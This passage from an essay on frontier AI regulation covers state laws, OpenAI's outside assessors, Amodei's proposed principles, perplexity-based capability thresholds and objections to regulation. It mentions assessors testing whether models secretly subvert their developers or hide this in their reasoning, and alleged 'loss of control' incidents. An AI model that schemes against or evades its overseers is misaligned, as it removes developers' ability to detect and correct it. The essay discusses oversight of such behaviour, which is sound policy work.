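| California's SB 53 | State law | No separate check | Summaries of risk assessments | Published report at release, then incident reports |
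| New York's RAISE Act | State law from 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, with faster incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Company-wide controls | Company-wide controls | Company-wide controls |

The state laws are weakest during training, when many faults begin. SB 53 covers companies' internal use of models, but through summaries that may arrive weeks after a company starts using a model.

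On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, an example of independent checking under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

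Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will check whether training rewarded subversion, whether determined testing can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

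These terms let the assessors see much more than a finished model. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees and that the agreements give them less. An assessor who has to request each file is less likely to come across something nobody thought to mention.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI. The rules would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the details in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

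| Principle | Trigger | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Training, internal use or release of a new frontier model | The company | It must also disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and audit | Frontier development | A government agency or licensed outsider | Authorities can block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuous | Independent people with access close to an employee's | They can see whether safeguards work in practice |
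| Waiting period | A large gain in capability | The responsible agency, which can extend the wait | The model cannot help to improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days |
| Safety to match capability | A model reaches a set level of capability | Authorities | They can block a model without matching safeguards |

The first two principles would add checks before training and before internal use. If Linnet's maker had not shown that its training environments were secure, an agency could stop the company from starting training, when it had spent relatively little.

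The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Suppose Linnet's maker trains a major new model every 180 days. With a 90-day wait, researchers would have three months to study each model before it could help improve its successor, and it could then help for only half of the 180 days. Older models could keep helping, so progress would slow by less than half.

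Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he argues that voluntary commitments are inadequate because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

Mowshowitz supports much of the proposal but wants to know how anyone would enforce it. The major laboratories already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks a company could easily game a risk report. His example is Anthropic itself, which wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate policy.

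Other critics want a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would remove the need to decide which safeguards are sufficient, but somebody would still have to decide which systems are too powerful, probably with the same imperfect tests.

Legislation has largely stalled in the United States. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, may still oppose them and can veto a bill.

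### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed an agreed threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The limits could change as safeguards improve.

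OpenAI wants to use perplexity, along with other evaluations, to determine when a model has reached a threshold. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that came next, average the negative natural logarithms, and raise *e* to that average. A lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

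Comparing perplexity across companies' models is difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 2,400. If the first model's maker divides the passage into 1,200 tokens, the perplexity is e^(2400/1200), or about 7.4. If the second divides it into 1,500, the perplexity is e^(2400/1500), or about 5.0. The second model looks better only because its maker divides the passage into more tokens. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters instead, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

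InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is serious because post-training could make a model much more dangerous without moving it past the threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal is still a basis for negotiation, because OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

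### A joint standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

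Such a body could settle technical questions faster than a legislature, and its members know the systems. For instance, it could publish a common test for sandboxes, so an outside testing firm wouldn't have to follow a different rule for each customer.

A voluntary AI authority would be weaker than FINRA, though. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and expulsion can end a broker's business. An AI company that quit a voluntary authority could keep selling its models. Congress could correct this by making membership compulsory and giving an agency the power to reject weak standards.

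### How much existing methods could prevent

The case for compulsory rules is stronger if companies already know how to prevent many accidents but don't always do it. The latest *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt good practice.

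Bengio and colleagues' discussion of sexual abuse images gives a plausible example. They describe the science in this area as comparatively mature and say the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and the need for safeguards that people cannot easily remove. The Hugging Face break-in also fits the claim, since OpenAI already had a monitoring system it could have connected. The break-in cannot have been part of the evidence discussed at the May conference behind the statement.

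The claim is an expert judgement and is not accompanied by a count of incidents. It also does not mean that existing methods are enough for the worst dangers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that present science does not adequately cover some severe risks. A law could therefore require known precautions immediately, but it would have to leave room for methods not yet invented.

### Objections to regulation

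Paperwork takes a fixed amount of work, so it burdens small firms more. Suppose a full safety case takes ten people a year to prepare. That is 0.2 per cent of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees but a quarter of the staff at a company with 40. Thresholds based on revenue and computing power protect most small firms from the heaviest duties, but a large developer may still pass its obligations on to customers through contracts. The clinic-software firm could receive a long questionnaire about Linnet that nobody there knows how to answer. Many of the downstream developers in Gao and colleagues' survey were already struggling with such demands.

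Rules can also entrench the companies that help to write them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have large safety teams, and they could choose standards that suit their own methods. A new company with a different and perhaps safer design might then fail to meet the standards because it used the wrong procedure. Regulators could reduce this danger by specifying the result a safeguard must achieve, and by giving universities, smaller developers and the public a say in the standards. OpenAI has proposed that common standards should accommodate different technical approaches, which will help if the final rules do so.

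Reviews also slow progress. If a model could help find a treatment, patients lose something when a review delays it by three months, and the review is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh that loss. Amodei's waiting period handles this better than a general pause would, because it restricts only the use of a model to improve its successors. Rivals abroad could still gain ground. Ninety days is up to half of the lead that Amodei thinks American models have over Chinese ones, although American developers would not lose all of that time.

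Weak enforcement is a more serious objection to the laws that already exist. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of even the smallest one's annual revenue. Under the EU's formula, a company with €500 million in turnover could have to pay €15 million. For the largest companies, losing a few weeks' sales would probably matter more than either state's fines, so the power to delay a model is important.

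Courts may provide some of the missing pressure to make safety work routine. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Plaintiffs can obtain documents that a company would not publish, but lawsuits take years and usually start after the harm.

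An agency with the power to block training could act earlier. To use that power well, it would have to compete with the companies it regulates for people who can read a training log, recognise a flawed scoring rule and tell a company with billions of dollars at stake to wait.
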